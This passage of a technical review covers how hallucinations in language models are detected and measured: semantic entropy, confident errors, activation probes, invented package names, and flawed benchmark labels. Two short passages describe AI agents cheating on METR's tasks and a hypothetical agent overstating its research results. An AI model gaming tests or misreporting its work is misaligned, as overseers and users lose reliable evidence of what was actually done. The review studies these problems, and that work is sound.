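Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step. Farquhar and colleagues also adapted it to longer texts, using 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. In this version, a model writes questions that each claim would answer, and the program compares several new answers to each question with the original claim. Regenerating a sentence from the biography doesn't work, because the new version may be about a different part of the person's life.

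### False answers that do not change

A confident error is a false answer that the model assigns high probability or repeats each time it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such errors hurt each kind of detector. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested detectors on two sets of questions. One set mixed correct answers with self-consistent errors, and the other replaced those errors with the same number of errors where the sampled answers varied in meaning. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

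| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best detectors to the worst, and often did worse than guessing. This is because an error repeated in every sample has zero entropy. No correct answer can score lower, so the error can at best tie with one. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if 80% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.4. A few results were slightly above 0.5, probably because the detector used its own ten samples, and some of these gave different answers.

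How common confident errors are depends on how researchers define them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question in a new setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these cases, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated correct answers from false ones.

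Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make high-confidence errors more common. About 20% of the errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

These figures cover only questions the model could answer, so they aren't shares of all hallucinations. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), also studied errors made with high certainty on such questions and found a similar range, 9% to 43%.

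*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included every error. It calls an error a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in correct answers. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The last four columns give the share of errors that were delusions under each measure of confidence.

| Model | Wrong answers | Token probability | Agreement between samples | P(True) | Stated confidence |
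|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |

The threshold isn't very strict, because many correct answers also fall below their own average. If a measure contained no information, errors would exceed the threshold as often as correct answers do, which could easily be half the time or more. By that standard, token probabilities were informative for all five models, but Mistral's stated confidence was nearly useless.

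The larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were consistent. Measured by agreement, delusions rose from 5.8% of all answers for the smaller Llama model to 9.2% for the larger one, and fell only from 12.8% to 10.4% for Qwen. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern across nine sizes of Llama and Qwen models. As models grew, errors that varied became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. But if the pattern continues, detectors based on agreement will catch a shrinking share of errors.

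In the most recent study, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded each question and changed the instructions and sampling settings. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of errors turned into correct answers at least once, while another 36% stayed wrong in every version without any expression of doubt. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

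When some of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", only 4% of the errors stayed wrong with no expression of doubt. Nearly all the other errors that the model never corrected now included at least one expression of uncertainty. Letting a model abstain therefore exposes many errors that it would otherwise state without hedging.

Kim and colleagues also ran seven detectors based on uncertainty. On average, these missed 34% of the persistent errors in the first test and about the same share of the errors that rewording could fix. They missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained in the second test. The similar rates in the first test may not contradict Tan and colleagues, because an error counts as persistent here if the model is wrong every time, even if it names a different wrong queen in each version. Semantic entropy can catch errors that vary in this way. The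 seven detectors also differed widely, so the averages are rough.

Asking a model to judge its answer can expose an error that comparing repeated answers misses. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question to which ChatGPT gave mostly the same false answer each time. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers, rated the risk of hallucination at only 0.1 out of 1. The paper's method, MetaQA, rewrites the answer as several statements with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, then asks the model about each separately. The model didn't confirm any of the rewritten versions of the false answer, so MetaQA gave the answer a risk of 1.0.

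The overall improvement was large but started from a low level. With Mistral 7B, the average F1 rose from 0.205 to 0.435. On one of the three datasets, where 51% of Mistral's answers were false, flagging every answer as false would give an F1 of about 0.68.

### What activations add

Probes were the only detectors in Tan and colleagues' comparison that still worked reasonably well on self-consistent errors. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect answers to questions with known answers and label each one true or false. They run the answers through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token. Each answer then has a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The simplest probe learns a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b:

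risk = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues use a slightly larger network for the same purpose. Once trained, a probe can score a new answer without a reference and with almost no extra computation.

The training is necessary because simple summaries don't show the difference. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) compared true and hallucinated outputs and found that their activations followed overlapping trends in every layer. Attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next step, was more spread out in the hallucinated outputs. An overall comparison can miss a difference that lies in a particular combination of activation values, and a probe learns which combination to use.

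The results for self-consistent errors are good evidence that activations contain information the text doesn't show. The sampled answers all agreed, as they often do when the model is correct, and comparing them detected the errors no better than guessing. But the probes ranked a false answer as riskier than a correct one 75–86% of the time.

*HACK* changed activations instead of reading them. It first separated questions the model could answer in another setting from questions it consistently got wrong. It then shifted the activations in a direction meant to make answers more accurate, a technique called steering. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors in the first group, but less than 8% in the second. The model apparently still had the information needed for the right answer when it got questions in the first group wrong.

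Tan and colleagues also gave answers by Qwen2.5 7B to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. The result suggests that much of what probes detect has a simpler explanation than the model knowing it is wrong.

| Source of the activations | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote the answers | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 |
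| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 |

A much smaller model that only read the question and answer was almost as useful as the model that wrote the answer, and a larger one was more useful. Most of the signal is therefore available to other models. Some of it may reflect how obscure or difficult the question is, which any model could pick up. The larger model may also have learned more of the right answers.

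A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Combining probes on two models improved detection of these errors in every test.

Probes need access to activations, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers usually don't. A customer could run the answers through an open model instead, as in the table above. Probes also need training examples with reliable labels. If the labelers can't tell that an answer is false, the probe learns to treat similar errors as correct. A probe trained on one subject can do worse on another, which the next section covers.

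Training on the hardest cases helps a little. In *HACK*, probes built specifically for certain errors outperformed general methods by 1% to 5%.

### Better than guessing

Despite these weaknesses, detectors that read uncertainty are often worth using, because they beat chance and many need very little computation. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues compared these detectors on the same answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of average AUROCs for question answering.

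| Signal | AUROC | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | A rating from the model |
| Average token probability | 0.67–0.76 | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 0.68–0.77 | One extra question and token probabilities |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.63–0.74 | Five extra answers and a comparison model |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | Five extra answers and a way to group them |
| Probe (a method called SAPLMA) | 0.74–0.81 | Activations and labeled examples |

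Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, who used twice as many samples and different models. The methods that need the least computation, which reuse numbers from the original answer, did at least as well as those that generate more answers. On other tasks, some detectors barely exceeded 0.5. None of the hundreds of results in the main table is below 0.5, although a few useless detectors should score slightly below it by chance. The lowest scores therefore aren't good evidence of a real signal.

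A detector like this can still remove many errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are false. If asked again, it would repeat 80 of the false answers every time and vary the other 120. Suppose also that a detector based on agreement flags 90% of the errors that vary, 5% of the repeated ones and 10% of the 800 correct answers. It flags 192 answers, of which 112 are false. The error rate falls from 20% across all the answers to about 11% among the 808 without a flag. But the model would repeat 76 of the 88 remaining errors, so asking it again won't expose them.

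## How the kind of task changes what must be detected

The OpenHalDet scores in the previous section came from question answering. The same detectors can do much better or worse on other tasks. Li and colleagues report that, with Llama 3.1 8B, the SAPLMA probe has an AUROC of 0.81 on questions, 0.67 on summaries and 0.93 on calls to software tools. This is partly because what counts as an error differs between tasks.

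### What counts as an error

| Task | Typical error | Reference | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A wrong fact | Known answers, or a search | Answer or claim |
| Summarization | A statement the document doesn't support | The document | Summary or sentence |
| Retrieval-based answers | A statement the retrieved passages don't support | The passages | Answer or phrase |
| Reasoning | A wrong result or an invalid step | The known result, the rules of the subject | Final result or step |
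| Code | A program that fails, or a call to something that doesn't exist | Tests, package registries | Program or name |
| Tool use | The wrong tool, or a wrong value passed to it | The request and the list of tools | One call |
| Other languages | As in the same task in English | Sources that cover the subject in any language | As in the same task |
| Images | Words that don't match the picture | The picture | Word or phrase |

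Short answers to questions are easy to label because the reference is a short list of acceptable answers, but longer answers are harder. *Halluscoring 2026*, the paper on a competition in Arabic question answering, notes that an answer about Islam can get the main point right but give the wrong verse number or attribute a saying to the wrong source. A detector that judges whole answers has to reject such an answer because of that one detail, even when everything else is right.

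Two accurate one-sentence summaries of the same article may have almost nothing in common, so a reference summary is of limited use for detecting hallucinations. The detector has to check the summary against the article itself.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and the model answers from them, so errors can also come from the documents. If a fetched web page wrongly names Urraca as the mother of Afonso II, the answer "Urraca" is faithful to the page but false, and a detector that only compares the answer with the page will accept it.

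In mathematics, anyone who has the correct answer can check the final number, but the steps may be wrong even if the number is right. For example, canceling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method doesn't work for most other fractions. A student who wants to learn to simplify fractions would call this an error, but someone who only needs the number might not.

### The same detectors on 17 datasets

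OpenHalDet runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from two Llama and two Qwen models. Eight of the datasets cover different kinds of question answering. The table shows how well the detectors separate wrong responses from correct ones. The last two columns give the highest AUROC any detector reached, first for Llama 3.1 8B and then as a range across all four models.

| Task | Datasets | SAPLMA, Llama 3.1 8B | Best detector, Llama 3.1 8B | Best detector, four models |
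|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 8 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Retrieval-based answers | 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70–0.84 |
| Summarization | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Science problems | 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Code | 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Tool calls | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Multilingual reading | 1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 |

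Even choosing the best detector after seeing the results doesn't lift the score for summaries above 0.70 on any of the four models.

Which family of detectors works best depends on the task and the model. The best detector used activations in 25 of the 32 combinations of task and model, and token probabilities or only the text of repeated answers in the other seven. For example, a version of SelfCheckGPT was best on summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, and P(True) was best on the same model's code. Detectors that use activations also vary widely in quality. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best of them averaged 0.75 and the worst averaged 0.57. The three families had almost identical averages on that model, between 0.659 and 0.665.

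For each dataset, Li and colleagues used 60% of the data to train SAPLMA and the other detectors that need training, and tested them on another 20%. Poor transfer between tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the low score on summaries, since a probe trained on summaries still scored poorly on them.

Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3.2 3B, the test portions contain about 2,000 trivia answers and 200 summaries, so the probe for summaries probably learned from about a tenth as many examples. But detectors that need no training also did poorly on summaries. One of them, average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.64 on summaries, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 on tool calls.

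The rigid format of a tool call probably makes hallucinations easier to detect. A model can word a summary in many ways, so a low token probability often reflects only a choice of words. In a tool call, the format and tool names are fixed, so a low probability is more likely to reflect the choice of tool or of a value such as a date.

The kind of question affects a detector's performance nearly as much as the kind of task. Within question answering, SAPLMA's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.72 on HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several documents, to 0.92 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. A detector's average for question answering therefore poorly predicts its performance on a particular kind of question.

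The four main models are small. A partial test with Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar pattern, with SAPLMA scoring 0.87 on TriviaQA but 0.61 and 0.70 on the two programming datasets. Leading models are much more capable than any of these models.

The labels may be a more serious limitation. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was right by comparing it with reference answers, even for programs, which someone could have checked by running them. A correct program or summary can look very different from the reference, so some of the labels are probably wrong, and this lowers the measured score of any detector. If half of all responses were wrong, and the judge mislabeled a random 15% of the right responses and 15% of the wrong ones, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.85. Detectors for summaries and code may therefore be somewhat better than they look.

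The code results are also imprecise because one of the two datasets has only 33 test answers. On that dataset, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.77. The benchmark also uses the test data to set the direction of each detector's score, which is why none of its results is below 0.5.

### Pictures and other languages

When a user asks about a picture, the answer can be checked against the picture, which both the user and the detector usually have. Locating the errors is still difficult. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams searched for errors in answers about images. Annotators had marked the exact characters that were wrong in each answer and sorted the errors into five types: things that are not in the picture, wrong descriptions of things that are, misread text,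 wrong counts, and everything else.

The best systems reached an average overlap of 0.51 with the annotators' marks. Overlap is the number of characters that both marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "three red boats" and a system marks only "three", the overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33. The systems also marked nothing in 31–46% of the answers, depending on the language, while the annotators marked nothing in 16–26%.

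The competition covered Chinese, English, French and Italian, and the language made little difference. The leading systems had an overlap of 0.48 in English and Italian, 0.52 in French and 0.53 in Chinese. English was, if anything, the hardest. But all four languages have plenty of text online, and the French, Italian and Chinese questions were machine-translated from English, so the results may not apply to languages with little training data, or to questions about local subjects that few sources cover.

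The Arabic competition shows that a reference helps even when it mixes the right answer with five wrong ones. In one task, systems first judged a chatbot's answer and then picked the correct answer from six options. In one version of the task, they could also see the options while judging. Seeing the options raised the teams' average score from 73 to 77 out of 100 on Islamic knowledge, and from 68 to 79 on a mix of subjects that included history, science and geography.

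In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors identify individual hallucinated words. They collected answers from six models to 1,500 questions about images and labeled each word as hallucinated or not. Averaged over five of the models, scores based on token probabilities had an F1 of about 0.25, and the best probes had 0.58. GPT-6.1 Sol, which looked at the image and read the answer, reached 0.71. It had helped label the words, which could inflate its score, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no part in the labeling, reached 0.69. A judge model that can see the reference, such as an image, seems to detect hallucinations better than a detector that relies on the answering model's uncertainty.

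### Moving a detector to new tasks and models

So far, trained detectors have mostly been tested on the kind of answers they were trained on. A company that adds a detector to its chatbot can't assume the chatbot's answers will be of that kind, because users ask about anything and the company may replace the model every few months.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this on four models and ten datasets. It first shows that probes work best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, reading these tokens instead of the last one raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. This may also help explain why hallucinations in summaries are hard to detect, since no single word determines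 whether a summary is right.

The researchers then applied probes trained on one dataset to the others. The probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need different skills, such as judging whether a film review is positive, they did no better than token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several internal signals of truth, each tied to a skill, rather than one general signal. A probe may also partly learn what difficult questions look like in one dataset, which wouldn't carry over to others. That would fit the finding in the previous section that probes on other models' activations work almost as well.

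A newer method tries to get around the problem by measuring changes in a probe's score instead of its level. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, let the model answer a question and then continue the conversation with 19 follow-up prompts. They score all 20 replies with a SAPLMA probe. If Sₖ is the score of reply k, the result, called SpikeScore, is the sharpest jump up and back down, or down and back up:

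SpikeScore = max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

Three replies with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.2| = 1.1. Scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 give only 0.1, although they are higher on average. If a probe trained on mathematics rates every answer about history 0.2 too high, the excess cancels out, because 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0. This removes one way a probe can go wrong on an unfamiliar subject.

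The SpikeScore method relies on models contradicting themselves more often after a false answer than after a true one. Deng and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on each of six datasets in turn and tested them on the other five. In all six cases, conversations that began with a false answer had more than twice the average SpikeScore of those that began with a correct one. Across four models, the method also generalized to new datasets better than the detectors they compared it with.

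SpikeScore requires a long conversation for each answer. Its experiments covered only questions and mathematics, not summaries, code or tool calls. A model that names Urraca and then defends the answer through all the follow-ups would probably produce no spike, so the method seems likely to be weak on confident errors, as other detectors are.

*Halluscoring 2026* tested teams' systems either on new questions or on answers to new questions from models that had not supplied any of the training data. Teams could not use search. On new questions, the best system had an AUROC of 0.77, down from 0.94 on the development data that teams used to prepare. Much of this drop is probably because the final test used only questions that the organizers had selected for triggering hallucinations, while the development data also included ordinary questions.

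Comparing the two final tests isolates the effect of new models better, because both used new questions from the same hard collection. Eleven systems, including the organizers' baselines, took part in both. Their AUROC was on average 0.027 lower when the models were also new, and nine of the eleven did worse. The best system on the test with new models still reached 0.77. In this competition, unfamiliar models therefore lowered scores much less than the change from ordinary questions to hard ones did. But the second test included only two new models, and others could be harder.

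The winning systems in both tests were small Arabic language models that read only the question and the answer. When a different model generates the answers, only the writing style and typical errors change for these systems. A probe is harder to transfer because the activations of two models don't correspond to each other and can even differ in number.

Shi and colleagues tried to solve this by training a probe on the image model LLaVA, then learning a mapping from each other model's activations to LLaVA's without labels for the other models' errors. On four of these models, the transferred probe scored 2 to 12 F1 points lower than a similar probe trained on the model's own labeled errors. A developer with a new model could therefore get a usable probe without paying for new labels, but it is hard to predict how much accuracy the probe would lose.

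### Errors that a program can look up

A program can check code for some errors automatically, such as references to packages that don't exist. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and language models sometimes make up package names. An attacker who notices this can register the made-up name and fill the package with malware, and anyone who follows the model's advice will then install it.

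In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models and looked up the packages they named. Churilov counted a name as missing only if two different registry query methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The last column of the table gives the rates recalculated for prompts that the models answered.

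| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Share of all responses with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code | Share of answered prompts with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
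| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per response. The per-response rate is low mainly because the model gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. Among answered prompts, it ranks third. Checking for invented packages involves no judgment, but which model looks safest still depends on whether a refusal counts as a success.

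The invented package names are plausible. All five models invented the same 104 names, which account for about 42% of all the invented mentions. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package. A programmer could easily miss the error, and a second model might not catch it because it may have learned the same mistake, but a registry lookup shows in about a second whether the package exists.

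But a mechanical check can also be wrong. Earlier versions of the study compared the names with old lists of packages, so they counted some existing packages as invented. They also confused the name used to install a package with the name that appears in code. The Python package opencv-python, for example, appears in code as "cv2". Fixing these and some smaller problems lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

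The lookup also checks only whether a package with that name exists. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup no longer flags it. Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Mathematical proofs allow a much stronger check. In Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, the checker tests every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow, however convincing it sounds. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the intended theorem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so reading it takes less work.

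### What makes an error easy or hard to catch

Some plausible errors are easy to detect, such as invented names of software packages. A plausible name can fool a reader, or a detector that relies on how the text reads or how sure the model is, but looking it up in the package registry shows whether the package exists. Few other references are as complete as a registry. For example, a web search may find nothing about a minor medieval queen even if she existed.

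Hallucinations are also harder to detect when a task has many correct answers. A tool call usually has only one or a few correct forms, so labels are more reliable and any departure from those forms is suspicious. A summary has thousands of acceptable forms, so even a detector that has the whole document must determine whether a rewording has changed the meaning, and people may disagree about whether it has.

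A test may also cover only part of what the user wants. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using tools. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable for measuring anything that long, but the gap shows that passing a test can be weak evidence that an agent did the work as intended.

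Open-ended research has no test to pass. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote up their results. The papers' original researchers scored the write-ups 2 and 1 out of 6 because neither made substantial progress on the questions. These reviewers had already spent months on the same problems, and few users have access to such reviewers.

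Without reviewers who check the underlying work, an exaggerated research result is hard to catch. Suppose an agent reports that its new training method works as well as the best existing one, but its experiments show only a small part of that method's gain. The claim sounds like any other finding, and the evidence against it is in the agent's code and experiment records, which a reader may need days to go through.

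## Why hallucination test scores are hard to compare

Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, than in the original experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. The two studies tested the same method under different conditions.

In the meta-study *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov argue that a score belongs to a pair, made up of a detector d and a benchmark B. They define the score as an average over the benchmark's test cases:

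S(d; B) = average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ), where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E))

As in the first section, x is the input, y the output and E the evidence. A conversion step, Π, puts the detector's result into the benchmark's format, for example by applying a threshold to a risk score. The metric μ then compares the converted result, ℓ̂, with the benchmark's label, ℓ. Changing the test cases, labels, conversion or metric can change the score even if the detector stays the same. The formula is a slight simplification, because AUROC and F1 are calculated over a set of cases rather than for each case.

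Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks along three axes. Provenance is where the errors come from. A model may have made them in ordinary use, or researchers may have provoked or planted them. Typology is how the errors are labeled, from a plain yes or no to a long list of error types. Granularity is the unit annotators judge, such as a whole answer, a claim or a stretch of text.

### One prediction, many scores

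Suppose a model writes "Afonso's mother was Queen Urraca of Castile". A detector marks "Urraca" as the error, and an annotator marks "Queen Urraca of Castile". Both found the same mistake, but the detector's score depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The two marks must be identical | 0 |
| Characters both marked, divided by characters either marked | 6/23 = 0.26 |
| F1 over characters | 0.41 |
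| The detector's mark must lie inside the annotator's | 1 |
| Both must pick out the same sentence | 1 |

In a similar example by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the metric and on whether annotators mark characters, words, names or whole sentences.

Human annotators differ in the same way. Belikova and Rykov studied 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in which several people marked the hallucinated text in each answer. In 1,403 of the 6,280 pairs of annotations that were not identical (22.3%), one person's marks lay inside the other's. Neither person is clearly wrong in these cases. For example, "Urraca" and "Queen Urraca of Castile" are both reasonable ways to mark the same error.

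They then scored each annotator's marks as if they were a detector's output, using the other annotators' marks as the answer key. One version of the key contained only the characters that most of the other annotators had marked, and a broader version contained every character that any of them had marked.

| Metric | Majority key | Broader key |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (F1) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character overlap | 0.561 | 0.462 |
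| Containment (F1) | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The same people score much lower on exact matching and much higher on containment when the broader key is used. Even with the majority key, people score only 0.288 on exact matching, so a detector with a similar score may be about as good as a person.

Belikova and Rykov propose the containment metric and show how to cheat it. Marking a single character inside each hallucinated stretch covers only 3.1% of the hallucinated text on average but gets a perfect score. They therefore recommend reporting containment together with a measure of overlap.

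### Labels that flatter detectors

Judging whole answers avoids disputes over boundaries, but someone still has to label thousands of answers as right or wrong. Many researchers have instead used an automatic measure called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, then computes an F1 score from its length. Under a common rule, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

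*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how scoring answers by word overlap can mislabel them. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written answers in a 12-word sentence that ends in "1813", and the reference is "1813". Only one of the 12 words matches, so the score is 2/13, or about 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. Another model says a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has "23 episodes" when the reference says "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

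The researchers relabeled the same answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows how the AUROC of several detectors changed for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore, which compares activations across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
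| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop in AUROC for token probability, but it calculates this by dividing the change by the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is about 31%. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, it may be more informative to compare the detector's advantage over guessing, which shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

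Answer length did best as a detector with the word-overlap labels because those labels treat long answers as wrong. Any detector that responds to length, even one not designed to measure it, will look good with these labels. Mistral often gave more than the bare answer, so word overlap marked only 7.8% of its answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct.

The size of the effect depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, token probabilities and semantic entropy both scored about 0.01 higher with the judge's labels, on average across three datasets. Readers of older papers therefore can't correct for word-overlap labels by subtracting a fixed amount.

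Labels from a judge model can also inflate detectors' scores. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark in which people checked answers against supplied documents. The team also had a judge model label the answers, and 74.9% of its labels matched the human ones. They then tested a detector that was nearly identical to the judge, but with three worked examples added to its prompt. Its F1 was 0.929 against the judge's labels but 0.692 against the human labels.

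Wrong labels can also lower a score. When the team randomly flipped 15% of the human labels, the same detector's F1 fell to 0.613. Wrong labels raise a detector's score if it makes the same mistakes as the labeler, and otherwise usually lower it.

Some label errors follow a pattern, such as marking correct answers as wrong when they include true details that the reference answer lacks. In one test by Valjakka and colleagues, automatic labels were wrong for 52.9% of the correct answers. After the researchers removed the extra details from the answers, the error rate fell to 23.2%. A detector that recognizes such details as true would lose points under the original labels.

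Refusals are another source of inconsistency. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while *Halluscoring 2026* treats hesitant wrong answers as ordinary errors. Such choices can change the scores a lot, as they did for the rates of invented software packages in the previous section. In one test in *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama refused to answer 924 of 4,150 questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of its responses counted as hallucinations.

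A program can spot "I don't know" without checking any facts, so counting refusals as hallucinations is likely to raise detectors' scores. Kim and colleagues found that detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident false answers, though those answers are more likely to mislead a reader. They also reviewed recent conference papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed from these papers, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

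### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a careful comparison with the answer key gives wrong labels if the key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, using problems and solutions supplied by experts. At first GPT-6 Astra appeared to get several problems wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in all of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

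An automated check also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer could be right. The team changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

*TheoPhysEval* measures problem solving, not hallucination detection, but errors in the answer key distort both kinds of score, and better models need a more accurate key. Suppose the key is wrong on three of 100 questions, and a model answers those three correctly. If the model gets 30 other questions wrong, it appears to make 33 errors, and only 9% of them are due to the key. If it gets just one other question wrong, it appears to make four errors, and three of them are due to the key. A detector that correctly rates those three answers as low risk would then seem to miss most of the hallucinations.

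Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key will miss any mistake that the model and the key share. Shared mistakes are unlikely in *TheoPhysEval*, where the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. They are more likely with trivia, because the model and the person who wrote the key may have relied on the same web page.

Older benchmarks contain such errors too. Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA, which many of the experiments on readers and detectors use, has incorrect reference answers. They also consider it saturated, since models have trained on its questions. Even the answer key in the *Pride and Prejudice* example is doubtful, because the question asks when the novel was written and 1813 is when it was published.

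An answer key can also leave out errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from an existing dataset in which people had described the errors, and found that they had often missed some. A language model suggested further errors, which people then reviewed. The total rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so almost a quarter of the errors in the new key were missing from the old one. If a detector had found any of these, the old key would have counted each one as a false alarm. The new key may favor detectors that resemble the model that suggested the additions.

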